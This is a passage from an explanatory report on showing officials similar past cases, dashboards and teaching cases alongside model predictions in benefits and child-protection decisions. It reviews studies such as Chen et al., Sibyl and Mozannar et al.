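Chen and colleagues call their numbers exploratory, and the study's design gives other reasons for caution. Most of the participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more careful than a busy official would be. They always decided alone first, so some of the later improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show what two neighbours add to the prediction alone.

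Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven preferred the feature weights, but seven of them had made better decisions with the neighbours. Ten preferred the neighbours and five had no preference.

### When a neighbour exposes an error

Chen and colleagues thought the neighbours worked mainly by revealing the model's mistakes. If the model had been wrong about two similar people, participants doubted its prediction about the present person. The table combines the researchers' counts from both tasks for the 78 decisions in which participants saw neighbours and the model was wrong about the present case.

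| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Participant got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

In this study, two wrong neighbours were an excellent warning that the model was wrong about the present case, since they never appeared in the 130 decisions where it was right. One wrong neighbour was much less useful, because it seldom stopped participants from following a wrong prediction and also discouraged them from accepting right ones. When the model was right and the participant had started out wrong, participants accepted the correction in 21 of 27 decisions if both neighbours were right, but in only 5 of 15 if one was wrong.

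These counts don't prove that the neighbours caused the difference, because the cases with two wrong neighbours may have been unusual in other ways. But participants' comments fit the idea that the neighbours mattered. Most of those who had started with the right answer were eager to discredit the prediction once they saw the model fail twice. When only one neighbour was wrong, they had the harder task of working out which neighbour was more like the present case.

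For this to work, the officer needs to see both the model's mark on the past claim and the settled answer. Suppose the model marked claim B as containing an error and a full check found none. The officer then knows that the model raised a false alarm on a tenant with the same earnings pattern and number of jobs, which gives her a good reason to open the wage slips. If the screen showed only that B had no error, she wouldn't know that the model had got it wrong. If the model had not marked B at all, she would instead have to ask why it treated two such similar claims differently, perhaps because of the rent.

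The nearest past claim can help an officer spot a mistake only if the model's mistakes cluster among similar cases. The model marks 80 of the council's 100 test claims correctly. Suppose it was wrong about the nearest past claim for 10 of the 20 claims it marks wrongly and for 8 of the 80 it marks correctly. The officer then sees a past claim that the model got wrong on 18 claims, and the model's mark is right on 8 of them, or 44 percent. On the other 82, she sees a past claim that the model got right, and the mark is right on 72 of them, or 88 percent.

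If the model's mistakes fell at random, the neighbour would have been wrong in 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. The mark would then be right 80 percent of the time whether or not the neighbour was a warning, and the officer would learn nothing from the neighbour. The council could check which case applies by running the same count on its own settled claims before putting any neighbours on the screen.

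### Why a matching case can persuade without informing

Even when the mistakes cluster, a reassuring neighbour raises the chance that the mark is right only from 80 to 88 percent. The increase may feel larger to an officer because she is looking at a real tenant whose claim turned out as the model predicts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, there were 33 decisions in which the model was right about both neighbours but wrong about the present case, and participants got 24 of them wrong.

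A matching neighbour also often isn't independent evidence, even though it looks like it. If claim A was in the training data, the model has already used the error staff found in it, so claim A is not a separate reason to suspect the tenant.

The similarity search matches claims only on what the council recorded. The tenant in claim A may have left a job off her form, while the new tenant declared everything. Their claims look nearly alike on earnings variation, rent and jobs, but the difference is in the wage slips, which the search doesn't use either. To use the match critically, the officer therefore has to ask how the two claims differ, and showing the cases alone doesn't make that easy. *EUCA* identifies this as a weakness of similar examples and recommends that designers let users compare the features side by side.

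Among thousands of past claims, there is likely to be a fairly close precedent for either answer. A designer who wanted officers to accept the marks could show only precedents that agree with them, and every example would be true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent), faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output) and utility (whether it helps people do what they set out to do). A precedent chosen because it agrees with the mark can be highly plausible but neither faithful nor useful.

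Similar cases are even harder to interpret in child protection. The county may have screened out the most similar past referral, in which case no investigation settled whether the child was at risk. A designer could show only investigated referrals, but screeners would then be comparing the new referral with families that someone had already thought worth a visit.

### Earlier and later experiments with examples

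Other experiments have been less favourable to examples. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin (2021) found that examples did less than feature-based explanations to help people rely on a model appropriately. With each case, Wang and Yin showed two examples that the model had classified correctly, one from the class it had given the present case and one from a different class. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because participants never saw a similar case that the model had got wrong. They also suspect that this selection method produced examples less similar to the present case.

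Kim and colleagues showed people prototypes of each class and asked them to rate how similar the present case was. According to Chen and colleagues, these participants followed fewer wrong predictions than people given feature-based explanations. Prototypes don't show the model's mistakes, so they can't have helped in the way that wrong neighbours did. They may have helped because the rating task made people compare the present case with the typical one and notice that the two weren't much alike.

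van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples with rules in a system that supports people with diabetes in managing their condition. A rule states where the system draws the line, while an example describes an earlier situation in which its advice proved right or wrong. Unsigned reading notes on *Evaluating XAI* report that rules helped people identify the fact that had decided the advice, and that neither style helped them predict what the system would advise next. That is a second-hand account and can't carry much weight.

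These results are too mixed to support a general conclusion about examples. The 2024 study of explanation styles found higher relative AI reliance with examples than with features, but the counts from Chen and colleagues suggest the opposite. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fact-checking research in which examples barely affected how well people judged claims and could lead them to rely on wrong advice. The studies chose their examples differently and used different tasks, which may matter more than whether the explanation was example-based.

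Some evidence supports teaching with counterfactuals. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and others in which people learned about blood alcohol levels and then made predictions about new cases. People who learned from counterfactuals were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for those given causal explanations and 59.0 percent for a control group. The gain is small, and it concerns what people learned about blood alcohol, so it does not show whether a counterfactual beside a recommendation helps people reject a wrong one.

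Zhang and colleagues combined nearest neighbours with counterfactuals. They borrowed the idea from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the prices of similar houses for the differences. Their program changes a comparable house step by step until it matches the house in question. At each step the user sees how much the model's predicted price changes, which a nearest neighbour alone doesn't show.

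In the experiment, 330 people recruited online estimated house prices or salaries and gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. One group saw similar cases unchanged, one saw a straight-line trend through them, one saw each case adjusted in a single step, and one saw each case adjusted step by step. The step-by-step group made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three. Unchanged cases worked about as well as the trend line and the single-step adjustment.

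Errors fell when people saw two neighbouring cases instead of one, stayed low with three and rose again with four. The study measured how close people's estimates came to the true value, not how often they followed a wrong prediction, so it offers little evidence about over-reliance. In a preliminary trial, one participant came to trust the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the details. An official with a long queue could easily skip them too.

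Kenny and colleagues repeated the income task with 14 language models in place of people. They gave the models the same kinds of information and compared each model's accuracy with no advice, with feature weights and with two nearest neighbours. For four models, the three conditions ranked in the same order as they had for people, but there are only six possible orders, so a model could easily match by luck. The results for all 14 leaned towards the human pattern, though for six the uncertainty was too wide to rule out no relationship or a reversed one. The method may help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but it isn't evidence of how officials behave.

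### Written explanations and charts

Much of the recent work tests explanations that contain no other cases. A language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any recommendation, and agencies may find such paragraphs easier to produce than a good set of precedents. The results for these paragraphs don't apply to examples, but they show what happens when an official gets more reasons to agree with a recommendation.

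Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Others also saw its written explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 predictions and learned the right answer after each one.

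People followed the predictions more often with the neutral explanation than with none, but they were no more accurate. A further, unplanned analysis suggests this was because the explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. The increase was about as large for wrong predictions, and sometimes larger. People who saw the prediction alone were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the terms used for the benefits office, the explanations would have raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, but neither could be calculated because the study didn't record people's first judgements.

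People may also pay little attention to explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most of the 283 people analysed also saw an explanation of which facts had counted, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. In 45 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. The researchers had hidden an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of the people who could have seen it missed it.

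That was a harsh test, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had no obvious reason to read on. Across all the cases, they took a little over half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Their accuracy did improve with the AI, from 65.5 percent on the first choice to 72.3 percent on the final one, so they were making some use of it. But an officer who agrees with a wrong mark most needs a warning, and she is probably the least likely to look at the neighbour that would provide it.

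The material shown alongside an explanation may matter more than the explanation's wording. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two source documents that they could open on the same screen. The verdict was wrong on half the claims. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

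Participants used the wrong verdicts 39 percent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32 percent with an explanation of the certainty and 36 percent with neither. Those differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups used the right verdicts between 71 and 76 percent of the time, so people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well whichever version they saw. They said they relied most on the documents.

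Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them. Having the documents on the same screen probably explains much of the difference, but every participant had them there, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The written explanations made people somewhat less likely to check. In the control group, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups given an explanation. The benefits officer's equivalent document is the tenant's wage slip, and a council that adds a similar past claim to her screen should monitor whether she still opens the slip.

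## Similar past cases in staff dashboards

A staff dashboard is an internal screen that shows officials a recommendation and information about it. Besides the score, it can show which factors contributed to the score, how the score would change if the facts were different, what happened in similar cases, and how often the system has been right before. A council that includes similar claims has to fit them in beside everything else an officer might need.

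SHAP, a method based on game theory, is a common way to calculate how much each factor contributed. Suppose the council's model estimates the chance of an error at 0.30 with no information about a claim, 0.50 with only the variation in earnings, 0.40 with only the number of jobs, and 0.62 with both. Adding the variation in earnings raises the estimate by 0.20 if it comes first and 0.22 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.21. The number of jobs adds 0.10 or 0.12, so its contribution is 0.11. Together, the two contributions account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.62. The officer can see that earnings mattered most and go straight to the wage slips.

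### Sibyl, a dashboard for screeners in Colorado

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a dashboard they designed with 19 child-protection workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model, much like Allegheny's, that used 461 factors to score a child's likelihood of removal from home within two years. One of the four researchers was also leading the work on the model, so they were not neutral about whether staff should use it.

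In this county, a team decides most referrals the day after they arrive. It spends five to ten minutes on each and discusses the decision only in the last minute or two. It spends much of the time before that listing risk factors, such as an adult's criminal record, and protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

The researchers first watched three teams decide seven to nine past referrals each, with only the score added to their usual information. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their intuition, and they had no clear way to work out why the two differed. They were unsure what the score meant for their decision and worried that colleagues might look at the number and stop thinking critically.

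The researchers then designed five views to address these problems and asked the screeners about each. Later, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no experience of child protection tried the dashboard on up to seven referrals each. After every decision, they marked which views had helped. The percentages below are out of 73 analyses by the screeners and 75 by the scientists.

| View | What it shows | Screeners' first reaction | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-experts |
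|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How far each factor raised or lowered this score | The most interesting view | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | The new score if some facts were different | Could look like advice, but useful to supervisors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Similar cases | Histories of past children with similar records | Could lead to poor decisions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Factor importance | Which factors matter most to the model overall | Too much for a live case, but useful in training | 0% | 0% |
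| Factor distributions | Typical facts at each score, and the share of children removed | Too much for a live case, but useful in training | 20.5% | 8.0% |

The case details scored far higher than the other views, but these figures are self-reported. The case details page also opened by default, so people had to look for the other views. Its layout matched the lists of risk and protective factors that screeners already made, which may be why it felt helpful. In the think-aloud experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the people who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with similar cases.

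Zytek and colleagues couldn't check whether the dashboard improved decisions, because the referrals had no real outcomes. To protect privacy, they combined callers' real descriptions with factor values that a program had generated to resemble the county's records. One participant noticed discrepancies between the description and the dashboard.

The reason participants gave most often for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own intuition, so trust ratings of this kind partly measure how often people had already reached the same answer. The scientists said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of their analyses, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. If those reports are accurate, experiments on lay people may exaggerate how much officials rely on a score.

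Even the favourite view confused people at first. It listed more than 400 factors, many with almost no effect on the score, so the researchers cut the default list to ten. The chart also seemed to suggest that two parents' missing dates of birth were protective, which one participant couldn't believe. The chart probably showed accurately how the model used the missing dates, but missing dates don't themselves protect anyone.

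### When a what-if control looks like advice

The sandbox let screeners change up to four facts at a time and see the new score. It also listed the score that would result from reversing each yes-or-no fact. In the early interviews, screeners had wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model can't be used to answer that, because it is based on which facts tend to accompany removal, not which ones cause harm. When the screeners saw the sandbox, they worried that people would misread it as recommending specific actions.

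The benefits officer could make the same mistake. If the model's mark disappears when she enters one job instead of two, she might tell the tenant that giving up a job would make the claim more reliable. The tenant would lose wages, and any income she had left off her form would still be unreported.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this kind of misreading in two experiments with 364 lay people in total. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system predicted he earned less than £30,000. A second group also saw a what-if explanation for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they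 would recommend each change to Tom.

People who saw the what-if explanations recommended the changes more strongly than people who saw only the prediction. They didn't think the factors predicted salary any better, so the explanations seem to have changed their views about what causes a high salary. In the first experiment, the explanations had no clear effect on how strongly people recommended taking an advanced degree or working in a different sector, which people already thought would help.

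In the second experiment, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors may not cause higher salaries. With the note, people who saw the what-if explanations gave about the same recommendations as those who saw only the prediction. A council could easily put a similar note beside its what-if control. But these participants read the note once or a few times in a session that lasted under ten minutes, and an officer who sees it on every claim may stop noticing it.

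An agency can find out whether staff read too much into a screen by asking questions that the screen can't answer. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) put such questions to 427 human resources managers in Germany, who could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The study compared recruitment dashboards that had no explanation with ones that showed important factors, what-if statements or ranking criteria. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked people whether a chart explaining a credit decision contained enough information to answer questions about the applicant. The council could ask its officers whether the tenant's form would be more accurate if she gave up a job. An officer who understands the what-if control will answer that they can't tell.

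Some workers want to change the facts used in the score to give a more accurate picture of the family, rather than to find out what would make a child safer. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami and colleagues asked eight Allegheny workers about controlling what goes into the score, and all eight expected this to help. They wanted to leave out a relative who had died, or to give less weight to a father's jail term from ten years ago.

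A screener could abuse such a control by removing facts until the score matched the recommendation she wanted to make. Two of the screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor suggested requiring a written reason. With these in the file, a supervisor could at least see what the screener had removed and ask why.

### The objection to deciding by resemblance

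Sibyl's similar-cases view searched for children in past cases whose recorded facts were nearly the same as the current child's. It showed their histories beside the current child's on a shared timeline, with each referral, investigation and removal marked. Before they saw the design, some screeners wanted to look at similar cases they had dealt with, while others thought there would be too much to take in.

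When they saw the design, they raised a more serious objection. They said staff aren't supposed to decide a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies.

Showing similar past cases could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a screener might see that three similar children ended up in foster care and send an investigator to the fourth family. If the investigator finds grounds for removal, the dashboard then has four similar cases that ended in foster care. If the screener had screened the family out, there would have been no visit and probably no removal, whatever the child's situation. The next screener would see a strong pattern without knowing how much of it came from the office's choices about whom to visit.

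One weakness of the search was that it gave every factor equal weight. The model's factors included the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so if the search used all of these, it counted age several times.

Zytek and colleagues left the view of similar past cases out of their user studies. County officials still thought it could be useful for reviewing unusual predictions after decisions had been made. To support these reviews, the researchers added more detail about what had happened in each past case.

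### Similar and unusual cases in Allegheny County

The Allegheny workers had worked with a score for years when Kawakami and colleagues interviewed them. The researchers presented ten design concepts to 12 screeners and supervisors over two visits, though not everyone had time to discuss all ten. One concept showed the outcomes of the three past referrals most similar to the current one, with examples from the county's records.

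Of the nine workers asked about seeing similar past cases, six thought it would be at least somewhat useful, two didn't, and one was unsure. Those in favour thought it could make decisions more consistent across the office. One screener expected to feel more confident in high-stakes cases with past trends and facts to "back up and support what you're trying to recommend." However, a screener who has already chosen a recommendation may look only for cases that support it.

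The most forceful objection came from a supervisor: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." The supervisor argued that what happened in a neighbour's house has nothing to do with what is going on in this one. A screener warned that colleagues might assume similar cases always end the same way, which would entrench existing biases. Another doubted that the screen showed the right facts, because many other things determine whether a child enters foster care.

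A third screener thought the value of a past case would depend on how much detail staff could see. The county's records leave out a lot. One screener pointed out that a mother's fourth referral might be the fourth report of the same incident, or might come from a feud between people who keep reporting each other.

A search that used case notes might do better than one that only compared numbers, but it would be hard to get right. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress. The tools could flag progress and departures from a family's plan, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker would recognise, and a similarity search could miss them too.

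The screener who warned about entrenching bias also asked to see what the tool had predicted in similar past cases and what had then happened, to judge how reliable the score was for that kind of family. Similar examples worked in much the same way in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The screener can use the past cases to test the score and still decide the current referral on its own facts.

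Another Allegheny concept flagged referrals that had few similar past cases. The computer counted the past referrals within a set distance of the current one. If there were few, the screen showed a warning that the referral was unusual and listed the facts that made it so. Workers preferred this to a curve showing the range of possible scores, which some found confusing or said they would ignore.

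One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had been treated in another county. Allegheny's data didn't include that treatment, the score was low, and the office had to screen the referral in anyway. A warning about missing records might have explained the score. But the supervisor who objected to similar cases saw no need for such a warning either, because a supervisor can see from reading a referral that it names no perpetrator.

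Nobody in the Allegheny interviews used a working version of any concept, so the six favourable answers show what some staff at one office expected to find useful. The Sibyl figures suggest that people may rarely use a view they asked for.

### Individual treatment and consistency

The supervisor was right that a family deserves a decision based on its own circumstances. But as Kawakami and colleagues point out, the score also depends on comparing families, since the model learned from thousands of past referrals. Removing the similar cases from the screen leaves that comparison in place and makes it harder for staff to see which families their case is compared with, and to object. A supervisor who thinks families can't be compared has reason to distrust the score as well.

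Experienced staff also compare cases from memory, and they probably remember cases that ended very badly more clearly than those that ended well. Three past referrals chosen by a fixed rule could be a fairer sample, if the rule compares relevant facts.

Families also have an interest in consistency. If the office investigates one family and not another with the same circumstances because different supervisors were on duty, it has treated one of them unfairly. Showing screeners past outcomes is a poor way to prevent this, because outcomes can depend on events no screener could have predicted. For example, a child may enter foster care a year later because a single mother died. To make decisions more consistent, a screener would need to see what colleagues decided about similar referrals and why. Even then, she might only learn to repeat a mistake the whole office makes.

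Showing staff similar past decisions is more useful where the records contain most of the relevant facts. Housing benefit decisions depend largely on rules about income and rent, so two tenants who match on both should usually get the same answer. In child protection, the decisive fact may be something the caller said on the phone, so a screener can learn less from a similar referral.

### Deciding, training and auditing

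An agency can use the same screen for live decisions, training or auditing, and showing similar cases carries different risks in each. In a live decision, an officer may judge a claim by its resemblance to past claims instead of by its own evidence. The council could reduce this risk by having the officer record a first view before the similar claims appear, and by showing the model's mark on each past claim beside the settled answer. Both steps take time, which is short in an office like the Colorado one, where a team discusses its decision for only a minute or two.

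Because nobody is waiting for an answer during training, a trainer can hide the outcome of a past case until the trainee has decided, then show the similar cases and ask how they differ. The Colorado screeners also thought the dashboard views showing how the model works overall belonged in training.

In an audit of many closed cases, the council could search for pairs of nearly identical claims where one officer accepted the model's mark and another overrode it. A reviewer would then read both files. One of the officers may have made a mistake, or the files may contain a difference that is missing from the data, such as a letter from an employer. Either finding would be useful, and because the cases are closed, the audit could not sway a decision about a tenant who is still waiting.

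Colorado officials said that reviewers had used similar cases to justify unusual predictions. To avoid this in its audits, the council should decide how to choose the comparison claims before anyone looks at the results.

Staff may also resist feedback on their own past decisions. When Kawakami and colleagues asked six Allegheny workers about receiving it privately, four expected it to be at least somewhat helpful, but the other two feared that managers would use it to monitor them. One supervisor suggested counting only outcomes within 90 days of the screening decision, because later events have less to do with it.

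### Dashboards and actual decisions

The Colorado and Allegheny projects recorded what staff thought of each design. *Better Together?* measured what happened in another study, also in a Colorado county, when staff used a much plainer screen. The screen showed each child's score and the likelihood of removal, but no contributing factors, what-if controls or similar cases.

For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children. Before it began, the county used examples to train staff not to decide by the score alone. One example was a child with no previous referrals but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the county must by law investigate whatever the score.

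Children whose teams could see the scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance). The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

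The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about things it didn't capture, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. This resembles critical use of the score, and may have happened because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history themselves.

The teams discussed the score from 1 to 20 but apparently never the likelihood of removal next to it, even though the screen was simple. Children with a score of 15, which sounds alarming, had only a 14 percent likelihood of entering foster care within two years. At a score of 20, the likelihood was 48 percent.

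The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether similar cases would have helped or hindered. The training doesn't explain the difference, since the same staff handled both groups of families.

Other experiments have measured decisions made with on-screen explanations, but the participants were not officials. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of its possible bias. The explanations made the decisions fairer, according to the study. However, a random number generator produced the explanations, so the study tested how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether a real system could give a correct warning.

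Random explanations can also improve accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help. Some saw the two nearest neighbours, some saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and some saw highlights on random words. All three groups were more accurate than people who saw no explanation. Perhaps anything extra on the screen made people look at the text again. If the council compared officers who saw similar claims with officers who saw only the model's mark, it could wrongly attribute an improvement to the similarity of the claims. To check this, it would need a third group of officers who saw past claims picked at random.

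## Teaching staff when a system errs with selected cases

The council could also hold a training session using past claims chosen to show where the model tends to go wrong. Officers may learn from them when to override it.

### Worked examples and teaching cases

A worked example is a case that the learner studies with its full solution before solving others. A trainer might give a new officer a self-employed tenant's claim with the accounts, the steps for turning a year's profit into a weekly income, and the correct benefit. The officer learns how to assess such a claim, whether or not the council uses a model.

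A teaching case shows where the model is strong or weak. An officer gets a claim that the model has flagged, without the correct answer. She decides the claim, then finds out whether she and the model were right. She might learn that the model often wrongly flags self-employed tenants. This helps only if she can already assess such claims herself, because otherwise she will replace the model's mistakes with her own. New officers may therefore need worked examples before teaching cases.

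Most research on worked examples comes from school and university subjects such as algebra and physics. Beginners often learn more by studying solved problems than by spending the same time trying to solve problems themselves. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner who is searching for a solution has little attention left for learning the method, and a solved problem removes the search. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that unguided practice teaches novice medical trainees little because they don't yet know which features of a case deserve attention.

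The benefit of solved examples shrinks as learners gain experience and can reverse, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows a method has to read steps she doesn't need and reconcile them with her own way of working, and she would learn more by solving problems. An officer who has assessed self-employed tenants for ten years probably has little to gain from a solved claim. But she may know no more than a recruit about a newly installed model, so teaching cases could still help her.

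Solved cases also work better when learners explain each step to themselves, such as why the assessor deducted one business expense and not another. Learners who only copy an answer may learn nothing. In a study cited by He and colleagues, school students used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to maths problems, then did worse once they lost access to it. Feedback also matters, because an officer who finds out that she was wrong can look for the fault in the rule she used, especially if the feedback explains the right answer.

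Trainers can also go wrong by preparing material before deciding what it is for. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* argues that researchers who design explanations of AI often make this mistake by inventing a technique before asking whether it helps anyone. It recommends what teachers call backward design, which means deciding first what learners should be able to do, then how to tell whether they can do it, and then what to show them.

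The paper outlines two exercises for Allegheny screeners. In one, they guess the tool's score for a referral and learn how close they were. In the other, they decide a past referral with the score visible and get immediate feedback. Nobody has evaluated either exercise, but staff who do only the first could become excellent at guessing a tool's scores without learning which ones are wrong.

### How a lesson spreads from one case to others

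In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a method for choosing cases and teaching people with them. They drew on education research, including Atkinson and colleagues' review of worked examples and Hattie and Timperley's review of feedback.

To choose cases, they needed an assumption about what a person learns from each one. They assume that everyone starts with a default, such as always following the AI. After a teaching case, the person applies its lesson to any new case that seems similar enough and keeps her default for the rest. If several teaching cases are similar enough, each has a vote in proportion to its similarity:

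support for a lesson = total similarity of the nearby cases that teach it ÷ total similarity of all nearby cases

Suppose a new claim resembles two teaching cases. The officer learned to decide for herself from the first, which has a similarity of 0.9 to the claim, and to follow the model from the second, which has a similarity of 0.6. The support for deciding herself is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the support for following the model is 0.4, so she decides for herself.

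Here the nearest-neighbour search described earlier serves as a theory of how people think, based on research suggesting that they make decisions by recalling similar experiences. The theory must also include a radius, meaning how far the officer extends each lesson. If she learns from a self-employed plumber's case to distrust the model, she might distrust it for all self-employed tenants, for everyone with irregular earnings, or only for plumbers.

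Mozannar and colleagues also assume that the training changes when people rely on the AI but not how well they do the task unaided. That is plausible for experienced staff, but new officers would probably get better at assessing claims as well.

### Choosing cases from the 100 claims

The method chooses cases greedily, picking the best next case without planning further ahead. A program calculates how many errors the learner would still make after being taught each candidate case with each possible radius. It adds the case that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats the search.

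Suppose the council's 100 test claims fall into four groups, and an officer who sees one teaching case from a group applies its lesson to the whole group.

| Group | Claims | Model's errors | Officer's errors alone | Change in errors if she stops following the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 50 | 2 | 16 | +14 |
| Self-employed | 20 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Shared custody | 15 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Recent movers | 15 | 1 | 5 | +4 |

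An officer who always follows the model makes 20 errors on 100 claims. The program first picks a self-employed claim as an example, because deciding those claims herself cuts her errors to 15. It then picks a shared-custody claim, which cuts them to 12. The program stops there because overriding the model on either of the other groups would add errors. She now gets 88 claims right, and could get at most 90 by choosing between her own answer and the model's, because both are wrong on 10 claims.

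An officer who never follows the model needs different cases. She starts with 30 errors. Studying a salaried claim teaches her to follow the model there, which cuts her errors to 16. Studying a claim from a recent mover then cuts them to 12. Both officers end up with the same rule, but a course made for one would teach the other only what she already does.

The council also can't choose cases by looking only at the model's errors. If the officer got 12 of the 20 self-employed claims wrong by herself instead of 5, the model would still perform worst on that group, but teaching her to override it there would raise her errors from 20 to 22.

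Mozannar and colleagues tested how much information the program needs about the learner, using simulated learners who followed the assumed rule. With 30 teaching cases and full information, the learners fell 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. The gap was 6.9 points when the program had no information about their defaults, but 13.5 when it had none about their accuracy without the system. Without any teaching, the gap was 16.7 points. An agency should therefore measure how well its staff decide without the system before choosing cases. The default probably matters more when there is only time for two cases.

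They also proved that greedy selection achieves at least about 63 percent of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. The proof requires every case within a lesson's radius to have the same best choice, but real groups are more mixed. The model is right on 10 of the 20 self-employed claims, so following it would have been fine on at least half of them. The council could accept a mixed group like this one, or look for smaller, more uniform groups that would be harder to describe.

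### Teaching each case

With the cases chosen, the officer goes through four stages for each one. For the self-employed claim, these might be:

1. She sees the claim with the model's mark and decides it.
2. She learns the right answer, whether the model was right, and whether she should follow it on claims like this.
3. She sees two contrasting claims from either side of the group's edge, such as a self-employed taxi driver, where she should decide for herself, and a driver on a taxi firm's payroll, where she should follow the model. She also sees a list of features that are common in the group.
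4. She writes a rule in her own words, such as "For self-employed tenants, ignore the mark and work from the accounts."

The contrasting claims are meant to keep the staff member from applying the lesson too broadly or too narrowly. Writing a rule is a form of self-explanation, and the trainer can read the rule to see whether she has misunderstood the lesson. A quiz score alone might not reveal a misunderstanding such as "The model is bad with drivers".

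### The experiment with 150 crowdworkers

Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching with selected cases on 150 crowdworkers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could type an answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The researchers had planned to use a real AI, but its errors formed only a few small groups. So they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others.

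Fifty workers went through the four stages with nine selected cases. Another 50 saw examples chosen by LIME, a method for finding the words that most influence an AI. This group solved half of the examples and wrote lessons, but got no contrasting cases. The remaining 50 had no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on 8 of them. The untaught workers could see the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it, while the others had to rely on what they had learned. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

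| | Selected cases | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when answering themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when letting the AI answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The workers taught with selected cases did about as well overall as the untaught ones, even though they couldn't see the AI's answers. They did better on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI. No group had both the lessons and the AI's answers, as the council's officers would, so the experiment can't show what teaching adds for an official who sees the recommendation.

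Only 25 of the 50 workers drew the right lessons, such as that the AI was good at music. Another 14 wrote rules about the type of question or rules that were too broad or narrow, such as "AI is good at people". The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the group of 50 who saw LIME examples, 14 drew the right lessons.

Workers with the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. The lessons may have helped, but careful people probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. Even these workers scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. The AI scored 46.7 over all the questions, so they chose when to rely on it little better than chance. The lessons stayed on the screen throughout the test, so forgetting them doesn't explain the result. People can apparently know where a system is reliable and still fail to act on that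 knowledge.

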